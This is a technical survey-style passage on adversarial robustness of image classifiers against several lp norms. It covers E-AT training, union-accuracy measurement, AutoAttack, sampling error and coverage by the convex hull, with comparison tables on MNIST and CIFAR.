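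Using the penalty in both the initial training and the fine-tuning raised union accuracy over the four attacks from 29.4% to 34.9%, and lengthened the last round of fine-tuning from 2.3 to 3.4 hours. Fine-tuning with MAX reached 36.0%, but its last round took 8.5 hours. Penalising the effect of random noise instead of an attack was faster, but often lowered union accuracy when used during fine-tuning.

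The penalty might reduce E-AT's loss of l-infinity robustness with little extra computation. However, the sequence contained no l1 attack, and l1 is the norm that competes most with l-infinity, so it is still uncertain whether the penalty would help with E-AT's own pair, l1 and l-infinity.

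## Measuring robustness in all three norms

E-AT trains only on l1 and l-infinity attacks, but its models still need to be tested against l2 attacks because they can be weakest there. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Croce and Hein's E-AT networks had 56.4% robust accuracy in l2, compared with 61.1% in l1 and 69.0% in l-infinity.

### The test procedure

1. Fix the three radii and choose the test images before looking at any results. Use the same images for every norm and every model.
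2. Run the model on the unperturbed images. An image that it already gets wrong counts as a failure in all three norms, since the attacker can simply leave it unchanged.
3. Attack the remaining images separately in l1, l2 and l-infinity.
4. Check that every successful perturbation is within its radius and keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. This catches mistakes in the attack code.
5. Record for each image which attacks the model withstood, and count the images on which it withstood all of them.

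With s_{i,p} equal to 1 if the model labels image i correctly under every lp attack and 0 otherwise, the union accuracy over N images is

$$U=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,1}\,s_{i,2}\,s_{i,\infty}$$

Anyone who needs only this number can save time by starting with the norm whose attack fools the classifier on the most images and leaving those images out of the later attacks. For a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT, the l-infinity attack leaves only 43% of the images to attack in the other two norms. This shorter test doesn't give separate accuracies for those two norms.

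### Ten images

The table follows ten test images through the procedure. "Yes" means that the model still gives the correct label.

| Image | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
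| 7 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The lowest single-norm accuracy is 50%, but the union accuracy is 20%, because the l1 and l-infinity attacks succeed on partly different images. Without the l2 attack, image 3 would count as robust and the union accuracy would be 30%.

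The first model's average over the three norms is 56.7%. Suppose a second model withstands the l-infinity and l1 attacks on the same four images, and the l2 attack on those four and one more. Its average is lower, at 43.3%, but its union accuracy is 40%, twice the first model's.

Real training schemes also rank differently by average accuracy than by union accuracy. In Croce and Hein's comparison of ResNet-18s trained from scratch, MAX and MSD have the highest union accuracy of the multi-norm schemes but the lowest average, 53.4%. SAT and E-AT tie for the highest average, at 54.2%.

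The three single-norm accuracies do not determine the union accuracy. For the E-AT network they are 43.0%, 66.4% and 53.0%, which are consistent with any union accuracy from 0 to 43.0%. The actual figure, 42.4%, can only be computed from the image-by-image records.

The "Union" score in *Generalist++* can mislead because it is only the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. An E-AT network with 34.98% l-infinity accuracy and 55.70% l2 accuracy gets a "Union" of 45.34%, although its true union accuracy can't exceed 34.98%. In the same table, ordinary l-infinity training has a "Union" of 50.68% and so appears to beat E-AT by five points. An l1 test would very probably reverse that order, since l-infinity-trained networks usually have l1 accuracies far below 35% at the standard radius.

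### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack is the usual choice for the attacks themselves. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 for l2 and l-infinity and added an l1 version in 2021. It runs four attacks, and an image passes only if the model withstands them all:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
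- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the network's outputs but no gradients.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Let z be the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, z_y the output for the correct label, and z_(1) and z_(3) the largest and third-largest outputs. The DLR loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

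Suppose there are three labels with outputs 8, 5 and 2, and the first is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.05 and the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the outputs by ten changes neither the network's decisions nor the DLR loss, but it reduces the cross-entropy to about 10⁻¹³ and makes its gradient so small that rounding errors can swamp it.

Running all four attacks is slow. Robust models take longer because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the forward and backward passes AutoAttack needed per image. For l-infinity attacks on 13 models, the average ranged from 192 on a model with no l-infinity robustness to 6,691 on one of the most robust.

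For adversarially trained networks, Croce and Hein found that the two APGD attacks alone give an accurate result, and they used only these for their large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. On MNIST they ran all four attacks, because FAB and Square Attack are sometimes stronger there than the gradient attacks.

The full set is also the safer choice for any network that might have gradient masking, where the gradients don't point an attacker towards the perturbations that would fool the network. Rounding, thresholds and randomness inside the network can all cause this. It can also happen with ordinary adversarial training. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 study in which the TRADES loss masked gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and loss weight. One precaution that takes little compute is to run all four attacks on a few hundred images. If Square Attack or FAB fools the model on many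 images that withstood both APGD attacks, those two are not enough.

### How much a weak test inflates a result

Croce and Hein attribute the drop in the MSD network's union accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 47.0% in 2020 to 41.4% in 2022, to their stronger attacks. However, the l-infinity radius also grew slightly, from 0.03 to 8/255 (about 0.0314). The network's accuracy falls from 82.1% without an attack to 43.1% at 8/255, or about 4.9 points per brightness level (1/255). If it falls at a constant rate, the radius increase of about a third of a level accounts for about 1.7 of the 5.6 points, and the stronger attacks account for most of the rest.

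The comparison is cleaner on MNIST because the radii were identical. Maini and colleagues had reported 58.4% for MSD and at best 42.1% for simpler combinations of attacks. Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on the networks Maini and colleagues had released and measured 48.7% for MSD, and 21.1% and 20.3% for the simpler AVG and MAX. MSD lost about ten points, while the best score among the simpler methods halved. A weak test can therefore distort comparisons by inflating some methods' scores more than others.

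Attack strength matters more in a union test than in a single-norm test, because a weak attack in any one of the three norms can inflate the measured robustness. The l1 attack most needs checking, since older l1 attacks such as SLIDE are considerably weaker than l1-APGD.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect attacks, a small test set leaves some uncertainty. If a model withstands all attacks on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is

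$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{1000}}\approx0.016$$

for 1,000 images and a union accuracy of 42%. That is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 45%. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

The difference between two models is even less certain. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2. Croce and Hein's converted ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 did about one and a half points better on CIFAR-10 when they started from l-infinity instead of l2 training, but the test used 1,000 images, so this lead is in doubt. Without a paired comparison, a test on 1,000 images also could not show whether MAX's small lead over E-AT in training from scratch is real. The 38-point gain from converting the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 is much larger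 than the standard error, so it is not in doubt.

The figure of 2.2 points assumes that each model faced its own random sample. When both models face the same images, as they normally do, many images are easy or hard for both and tell us nothing about which is better. Only the images on which the models disagree matter. If the first model alone withstands the attacks on b images, and the second alone on c images, the standard error of the difference is

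$$\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose the first model scores 44.0% and the second 42.4% on the same 1,000 images. If they disagree on 64 images, with b = 40 and c = 24, the standard error of the 1.6-point gap is 0.8 points, so the gap is two standard errors. If they disagree on 200, with b = 108 and c = 92, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gap could easily be chance. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which applies unless researchers release their image-by-image results.

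Averaging over several training runs reduces the error from random starting weights and batch order, but if every run is tested on the same 1,000 images, the uncertainty from the choice of images remains. A weak attack always makes the measured accuracy too high, and neither more runs nor more images can correct this.

### Testing every radius at once

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one radius per norm. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If d_i is the size of the smallest one found for image i, then the robust accuracy at any radius ε is

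$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Images that the model already gets wrong have d_i = 0. One run per norm therefore gives the whole curve. The true smallest perturbation may be smaller than the one found, so the curve can be too high but never too low.

Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD to this task by giving each image its own radius, which shrinks after a step that fools the model and grows after one that doesn't. Because no single attack is best on every image, they also combined this attack with several existing minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest perturbation any of them found. They divided a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per extra pass. They chose this allocation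 on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

At the standard radius and with 12,000 passes per image, the combined attack was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models in l2, on 10 in l1 and on 5 in l-infinity. On average, robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower under the combined attack than under AutoAttack in l2 and 0.6 points lower in l1, but 0.2 points higher in l-infinity. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model with an l2 accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combined attack. The combined attack would therefore be a useful check on AutoAttack's results in l2 and l1.

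The choice of radius can also decide which model looks better. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. At the standard radius of 0.5, one l-infinity-trained model led a model trained on all three norms 71.1% to 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger radii.

Scionis and colleagues report each norm separately, but the same data can also give union accuracy. For each image, take the size of the smallest perturbation in l1, l2 and l-infinity that changes the classifier's prediction. The image counts as robust if each size exceeds the radius for its norm. An image with sizes of 15, 0.7 and 0.02 fails at the standard CIFAR-10 radii because 0.02 is less than 8/255, but it would pass with an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Someone who has not settled on a threat model can therefore try many sets of radii without running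 new attacks.

Minimum-norm attacks can also save time when comparing models. Further search can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's final curve, the search can stop. The main weakness of this collection is that every attack in it uses gradients, so testing a model with gradient masking still requires Square Attack or another gradient-free attack.

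### Public models under more than one norm

In April 2026, *Auto-ART* audited ten l-infinity-trained models whose robust accuracies on the public leaderboard range from 43% to 71%. It used five kinds of attack: l1, l2, l-infinity, spatial changes and changes to an image's content. Accuracy under the most damaging kind, typically l1, was 23.5 points lower than l-infinity accuracy, while mean accuracy across all five kinds was 12.3 points lower. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but by the paper's own results that gap is 11.2 points.

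The audit probably understates the problem. Its only l1 attack is the older EAD, at radii from 1 to 10, all below the standard 12. It also uses the lowest of the accuracies under the five kinds of attack, which can be higher than the share of images that withstand all five. It covers only CIFAR-10, and its single author built the software it promotes.

Scionis and colleagues' results at the standard radii include eleven l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models with real l-infinity robustness. Under AutoAttack, these models average 60.7% accuracy in l-infinity but only 10.2% in l1, where the best reaches 16.5%. The average drop is about 50 points, more than twice the audit's figure, so a high place on an l-infinity leaderboard is not evidence of robustness in l1.

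### Where results stand in 2026

*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) derives its specialised subnetworks from two starting networks, one trained on l1 attacks and the other on l-infinity attacks. A curve connects their weights θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

Every point on the curve is a complete network. Training adjusts only part of ω, the weights that set how the curve bends, to make networks along the whole curve resist attacks. Networks at different points have different strengths. The method selects four of them, the best on unattacked images and the best against attacks in each norm, and copies three influential layers from each into a single network. In each of these layers, a small router selects which of the four copies processes the image.

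| Dataset and network | Radii (l1, l2, l-infinity) | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 75, 2, 4/255 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 39.7 |

The last three columns give union accuracy in per cent. ERMC is an earlier method that also trains a curve but uses just one network from it. The gains over ERMC are 2.4 and 2.1 points, somewhat smaller than those over MSD. There is no comparison with E-AT.

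Attackers can also target the routers. *Robust CurveMoE* includes an l-infinity attack that steers an image towards the copy specialised in l1 while also fooling that copy. Accuracy under this attack is 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, below the reported union accuracies of 18.2% and 39.7%. If the attack uses the same l-infinity radius, the true union accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under this attack. That would eliminate the lead over MSD on CIFAR-100 and leave a lead of about two points on ImageNet-100.

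Standard attacks can miss this weakness. When the method accepted more specialised networks from the curve, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under ordinary l-infinity attacks but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the router attack. Any defence with an unusual component needs testing with both AutoAttack and an attack designed for that component.

Neither row is comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-100 has a tenth as many as ImageNet and is tested with a much smaller l1 radius. E-AT is better compared with RAMP's best results from 2024, 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on the full ImageNet, because the radii are the same.

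Like E-AT, RAMP trains only on l1 and l-infinity attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* uses only those two norms for its starting networks, then trains the curve and the final network with MSD on all three. For CIFAR-100 the l2 attacks may be unnecessary, since the radii are the same as for CIFAR-10 and the hull covers an l2 radius of 0.61. For ImageNet-100 the hull covers only √(75 × 4/255) ≈ 1.08, little more than half the l2 radius of 2, so training on l1 and l-infinity alone would not be enough even for a linear classifier. The best variant in *Generalist++*, by that paper's own "Union" measure, trains on l-infinity and l2 but not l1.

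## Recognising perturbations that the two norms do not cover

A network trained only on l1 and l-infinity attacks can still be vulnerable to l2 attacks if the l2 radius exceeds the covered radius. Practitioners can use the formula to check for this before training starts, but it does not cover attacks outside all three balls, such as adding fog to the picture or repainting a few pixels.

### MNIST, where the l2 radius is slightly too large

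Maini and colleagues tested their MNIST networks at radii of 10 in l1, 2 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, kept these radii when they tried E-AT on the same architecture. Here e1/e-infinity is 33⅓, so the hull covers an l2 radius of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{33+(1/3)^2}}\approx1.74$$

The test radius of 2 is 15% larger, so even on a linear classifier, an l2 attack can change the score by up to 15% more than the stronger of the two training attacks.

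The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over several runs. The last two rows describe a repair that starts from the l2-trained network.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 98.9 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| l2 only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| l1 only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| SAT | 98.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
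| Uniform alternation | 98.8 | 67.1 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 45.9 |
| E-AT | 98.7 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| l2 only, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 96.9 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
| l2 only, then 5 epochs of E-AT | 97.4 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

SAT, which also trains on l2 attacks, beats E-AT by 3.3 points in the union. The two schemes are about equally accurate in l1, and E-AT is seven points better in l-infinity, but it is 9.3 points worse in l2, where the formula predicts a weakness. On CIFAR-10, where the standard radii pass the check, E-AT's ResNet-18 was only 1.6 points behind SAT's in l2 and was ahead in the union.

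The MNIST result is noisy. E-AT's union accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs, compared with 1.3 for SAT, and its best run reached 54.4%, compared with 55.3% for SAT's best. The formula also does not account for the pixel range, which matters on MNIST because most pixels are fully black or white and can change in only one direction. A 15% excess is small enough that the close agreement with the theory may be partly luck.

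Croce and Hein's repair starts from a network already trained on l2 attacks and raises the training radii to 14 in l1 and 0.33 in l-infinity, which cover an l2 radius of 2.16. The test radii stay the same. After five epochs of E-AT, mean union accuracy is 56.2%, and the best run reaches 57.5%, 2.2 points above SAT's best run. Accuracy is about a point lower on unperturbed digits and, compared with E-AT from scratch, eight points lower in l-infinity. Between the third and fifth epochs, the network lost 1.9 points in l2 and gained 3.1 in l-infinity, so stopping too late could undo the benefit of the l2 start.

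Increasing the radii alone lowered union accuracy when Croce and Hein trained from random weights. They suspect that the task became too hard to learn, since adversarial training in a single norm can also fail at large radii. They didn't try increasing the radii gradually, which Tramèr and Boneh had done on MNIST.

The repair still requires l2 attacks, because someone has to run them to train the starting network. It is attractive when an l2-robust model already exists. Otherwise, SAT is the simpler choice at these radii.

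### CIFAR-10 at two other sets of radii

Jiang and Singh trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii that fail the check by much more than the MNIST radii do. Both sets use an l1 radius of 12. With an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the hull covers l2 perturbations only up to a radius of 0.31, while the test uses 0.5. With 8/255, it covers them up to 0.61, while the test uses 1.5.

They compared E-AT, MAX and RAMP, but did not run MSD. *S2O* (March 2026) later added its weight regulariser to RAMP at the same radii. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained from scratch.

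| Radii (l1, l2, l-infinity) | Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | MAX | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | E-AT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
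| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | MAX | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

At an l2 radius of 1.5, E-AT fails as the formula predicts. Its l2 accuracy is the lowest of the three norms and determines its union accuracy, which is 11.6 points below RAMP's. Fine-tuning an existing robust network narrows the gap to 5.4 points, with 31.5% for E-AT, 36.6% for MAX and 36.9% for RAMP. Enlarging the training radii, as on MNIST, is not realistic here because, with the l-infinity radius at 8/255, the l1 radius would have to rise from 12 to about 72. Training has to include l2 attacks, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by about nine points.

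At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the formula correctly predicts a weakness but misidentifies its source. E-AT trails RAMP by 3.7 points in union accuracy, but almost none of that gap comes from l2. Robustness is weakest against the l1 attack, and every image that survives it also survives the other two attacks.

A corner of the l-infinity ball has an l2 norm of 2/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.43, so the whole l-infinity ball lies inside the l2 ball of radius 0.5. Any network that withstands every perturbation in the l2 ball therefore also withstands every perturbation in the l-infinity ball. E-AT still uses a good part of its batches for l-infinity attacks, and it would be better to use those batches for l1 attacks.

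Training on l1 attacks alone might even be enough. Croce and Hein's l1-trained ResNet-18 was 59.5% accurate in l1 at radius 12 and 64.9% in l2 at radius 0.5. Its l-infinity accuracy at 2/255 should be no lower than its l2 accuracy, because the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball. Its union accuracy at these radii could therefore be as high as 59.5%, about the same as RAMP's, with only one attack per batch. Finding the actual figure would require running all three attacks on the same images.

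*S2O* adds little to this comparison. Its regulariser penalises correlations between the network's weights, estimated from how strongly the outputs of units in the last layer vary together. Adding it to ordinary l-infinity training makes each epoch about 20% longer, and adding it to RAMP raises union accuracy by 0.8 and 0.4 points. The figures for the other three methods are identical to Jiang and Singh's, so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs. Even with all 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the gains could easily be noise.

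### How far the l2 radius can exceed the covered radius

E-AT never uses the l2 radius in training, so anyone can train a model with it once and test that model at increasing l2 radii. Jiang and Singh's results allow this comparison for models trained with an l1 radius of 12 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255, where the convex hull of the two balls contains the l2 ball of radius 0.61.

| l2 radius tested | l2 accuracy | l-infinity accuracy | Union accuracy |
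|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.6 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| 0.75 | 57.6 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| 1.0 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 |

The l2 accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows, with no sharp drop at the covered radius of 0.61. Union accuracy hardly changes until l2 becomes the weakest norm. Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts this at an l2 radius of about 1.14, nearly twice the covered radius.

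The slack exists because l-infinity attacks already defeat 59% of the images, so the l2 attack has to become very strong before it lowers the union accuracy much further. On MNIST, the E-AT network withstands l-infinity attacks on 69% of images, which leaves far less slack, and an excess of 15% was apparently enough to lower the union accuracy noticeably.

A failed check is therefore a reason to test in l2, not proof that E-AT will do badly. This also fits the theory, since the formula describes the worst linear classifier and most networks will do better than that.

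### When one norm is much harder than the other

E-AT also has a weakness at unusual radii that is unrelated to coverage. Jiang and Singh varied the l1 and l-infinity radii while keeping the l2 radius at 0.5. The table shows five of these settings, again for ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

| l1 radius | l-infinity radius | Covered l2 radius | E-AT, l-infinity | E-AT, l1 | E-AT, union | RAMP, union |
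|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 43.1 | 63.9 | 42.8 | 46.0 |
| 12 | 4/255 | 0.43 | 58.9 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 57.4 |
| 18 | 8/255 | 0.75 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| 12 | 12/255 | 0.75 | 28.8 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 12 | 16/255 | 0.87 | 18.8 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 25.0 |

The first two rows fail the check and the other three pass it. E-AT trails RAMP in all five rows, and the gap is largest in the last, where the hull contains the l2 ball by a wide margin. E-AT's weakest norm is never l2 in these settings.

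The sampling rule is a more likely cause. In the last row, E-AT's errors are 81.2% in l-infinity and 52.3% in l1, which would give l-infinity a probability of only 0.61. About four batches in ten would still go to l1, although the network is already 29 points more accurate there. RAMP trains each image on whichever attack has the higher loss, and it ends with a much more even 25.7% in l-infinity and 32.6% in l1. If one norm is far harder than the other, running both attacks on every batch may be worth the extra computation, even when the covered-radius check passes.

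### Choosing the norms by volume

Jiang and Singh's alternative to the covered-radius check is to train on the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, although at the standard CIFAR-10 radii this rule doesn't give the pair they use. They argue that a larger ball gives the attacker more room to search, and that the convex hull of the two largest balls includes most of the smallest. In d dimensions the volumes are

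$$V_1=\frac{(2e_1)^d}{d!},\qquad V_2=\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,e_2^{\,d}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)},\qquad V_\infty=(2e_\infty)^d$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The table again gives the side of a cube with the same volume as each ball.

| Setting (l1, l2, l-infinity) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.063 | l2 and l-infinity |
| CIFAR-10: 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.016 | l1 and l2 |
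| CIFAR-10: 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 0.021 | 0.112 | 0.063 | l2 and l-infinity |
| ImageNet: 255, 2, 4/255 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.031 | l2 and l-infinity |

At the standard radii for both datasets, the rule leaves out l1. This would be a serious mistake on ImageNet, because all five models that Croce and Hein converted with E-AT were least robust to l1 attacks.

Volume is the wrong measure because, in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of it belongs to perturbations that change every value slightly. L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, which lie in the corners of the l1 ball, where there is almost no volume. For example, a linear classifier might put a weight of 1 on 24 mid-grey pixel values and 0 on the rest. At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, an l1 attack can move each of the 24 values by 0.5 and change the score by 12. An l2 attack can change it by 2.4 and an l-infinity attack by 0.75. Training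 against the two weaker attacks gives little protection against the l1 attack, however much volume their balls have.

The rule does better at the two unusual settings. With an l-infinity radius of 2/255, it drops l-infinity, which is correct because the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball. With an l2 radius of 1.5, it drops l1. The hull of the other two balls doesn't cover the l1 ball, since the l2 attack on the 24-value classifier still changes the score by only 7.3. But RAMP's network is 51.1% accurate against l1 attacks and 37.2% against l2 attacks, so leaving out l1 evidently didn't reduce the union accuracy there.

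A safer test is whether any of the three balls fits inside another or inside the convex hull of the other two. If none does, training should include all three norms.

### Attacks that change a few pixels completely

The l0 "norm" counts how many places an attacker changes, with no limit on the size of each change. On colour images researchers usually count pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value can move by up to 1, so repainting 18 pixels can produce an l1 norm as large as 54, while the standard limit is 12. A repainting that exceeds this limit is also outside the convex hull, because a perturbation that changes fewer than 383 values lies in the hull only if it lies in the l1 ball.

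Other familiar edits have even larger l1 norms. A 5 by 5 pixel patch can reach 75, and a one-pixel-wide frame around a CIFAR-10 image, which covers 124 pixels, can reach 372. Shifting a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel changes 32 pixels completely and gives a norm of 96, although a person might not notice. The largest-k test can show whether any such edit lies in the hull.

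Robustness in l1 does carry over to l0 when the number of changed values is small enough, and the argument needs no assumption that the network is linear. It is easiest to see through the measures between l0 and l1, which use a power p below 1:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 0<p<1$$

When p is below 1, lp is not a true norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, and its balls are not convex. But each ball lies inside the l1 ball of the same radius. If δ is scaled so that the |δ_i|^p sum to 1, then every |δ_i| is at most 1. Raising such a number to a power below 1 never makes it smaller, so the |δ_i| sum to at most 1.

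Comparing balls of the same radius makes the protection look weaker than it is. For p = 1/2, changing m values by 1 each gives a measure of m², so a radius of 12 pays for only three such changes. In an image, however, no value can change by more than 1, which gives the stronger inequality

$$\|\delta\|_1\le\sum_i|\delta_i|^p$$

A network that withstands l1 attacks at radius 12 therefore withstands every perturbation for which the sum on the right is at most 12. For p = 1/2, that is a radius of 144. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of changed values, so the guarantee covers changes to up to 12 values, or four colour pixels. It does not cover an attack on 18 pixels, which can change 54 values.

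*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes attacks with p below 1 as a soft version of l0. The attacker can change some pixels completely and others slightly, and the slight changes count for less than they would under l0. With p = 1/2, changing a value by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum, compared with 1 under l0 and 0.01 under l1.

Levine and Feizi built a defence with provable guarantees for such attacks by extending their earlier defence for l1. For each pixel value, the method cuts the range from 0 to 1 into bins at random positions and gives the network only the limits of the bin that contains the value. Two close values usually fall in the same bin, so the network receives the same input for both. In the l1 version, all bins have the same width, so the chance of separating two values grows in proportion to their difference. The extended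 version also draws the width at random, from a distribution that makes this chance equal to the difference raised to the power p, divided by a constant α.

Any output between 0 and 1, averaged over the random bins, can then change by at most the sum of the |δ_i|^p divided by α. If the correct label averages 0.9, the next highest label averages 0.1 and α is 10, the prediction stays correct as long as the sum is below 4. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, so the program can compute the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples. E-AT offers no such proof, but the two defences protect against different perturbations, and Levine and Feizi noted in 2022 that attacks with p below 1 had yet to appear in practice.

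L0 attacks are a more immediate concern. Adding one to the attacks E-AT draws from would probably take extra work, because Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that remedies for catastrophic overfitting in other norms did not adequately prevent it in l0.

### Eight attacks that E-AT never saw

In 2022, Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks against eight attacks that the two norms do not cover. Three were sparse: they changed 18 pixels, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels placed anywhere, or a frame one pixel wide. The other five came from a 2019 collection by Kang and colleagues and used an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. They added fog, snow or wavy stripes (Gabor noise), warped the picture slightly (elastic), or altered the numbers stored in a JPEG file.

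The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a model of human perception to limit its training attacks. Only the PAT column is for a different network, a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Ordinary training | l-infinity only | l2 only | l1 only | PAT | SAT | MAX | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
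| Patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 2.6 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 44.9 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
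| All eight | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

E-AT gets most of the benefit of each norm it trains on. It nearly matches the l1 model against repainted pixels and the l-infinity model against snow and Gabor noise, and it does much better than both against JPEG attacks. It withstands all eight attacks on 15.9% of images, almost twice the share of the best single-norm model. Its 0.6-point lead over MAX is smaller than the sampling error.

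Fog is the exception, as E-AT is 12.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network under the fog attack. Training a network to resist lp attacks can therefore make it more vulnerable to other kinds of perturbation. E-AT doesn't help against natural damage either. On a standard set of images degraded by blur, noise and other effects that no attacker had optimised, E-AT scored 71.3%, the ordinary network 71.6% and the l2 model 79.2%.

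Jiang and Singh ran a similar test in 2024 without the patch and the frame. Their WideResNet-28-10 trained with RAMP withstood all six remaining attacks on 26.1% of images, compared with 24.4% for MAX, 21.9% for E-AT and 19.1% for l-infinity training alone. E-AT's advantage over single-norm training is much smaller here than in 2022. The attacks were also milder, with nine repainted pixels instead of 18 and half the JPEG budget. Their l0 attack also looks weak, because a network designed for natural corruptions scored 74.1% against it but 0% against the JPEG attack.

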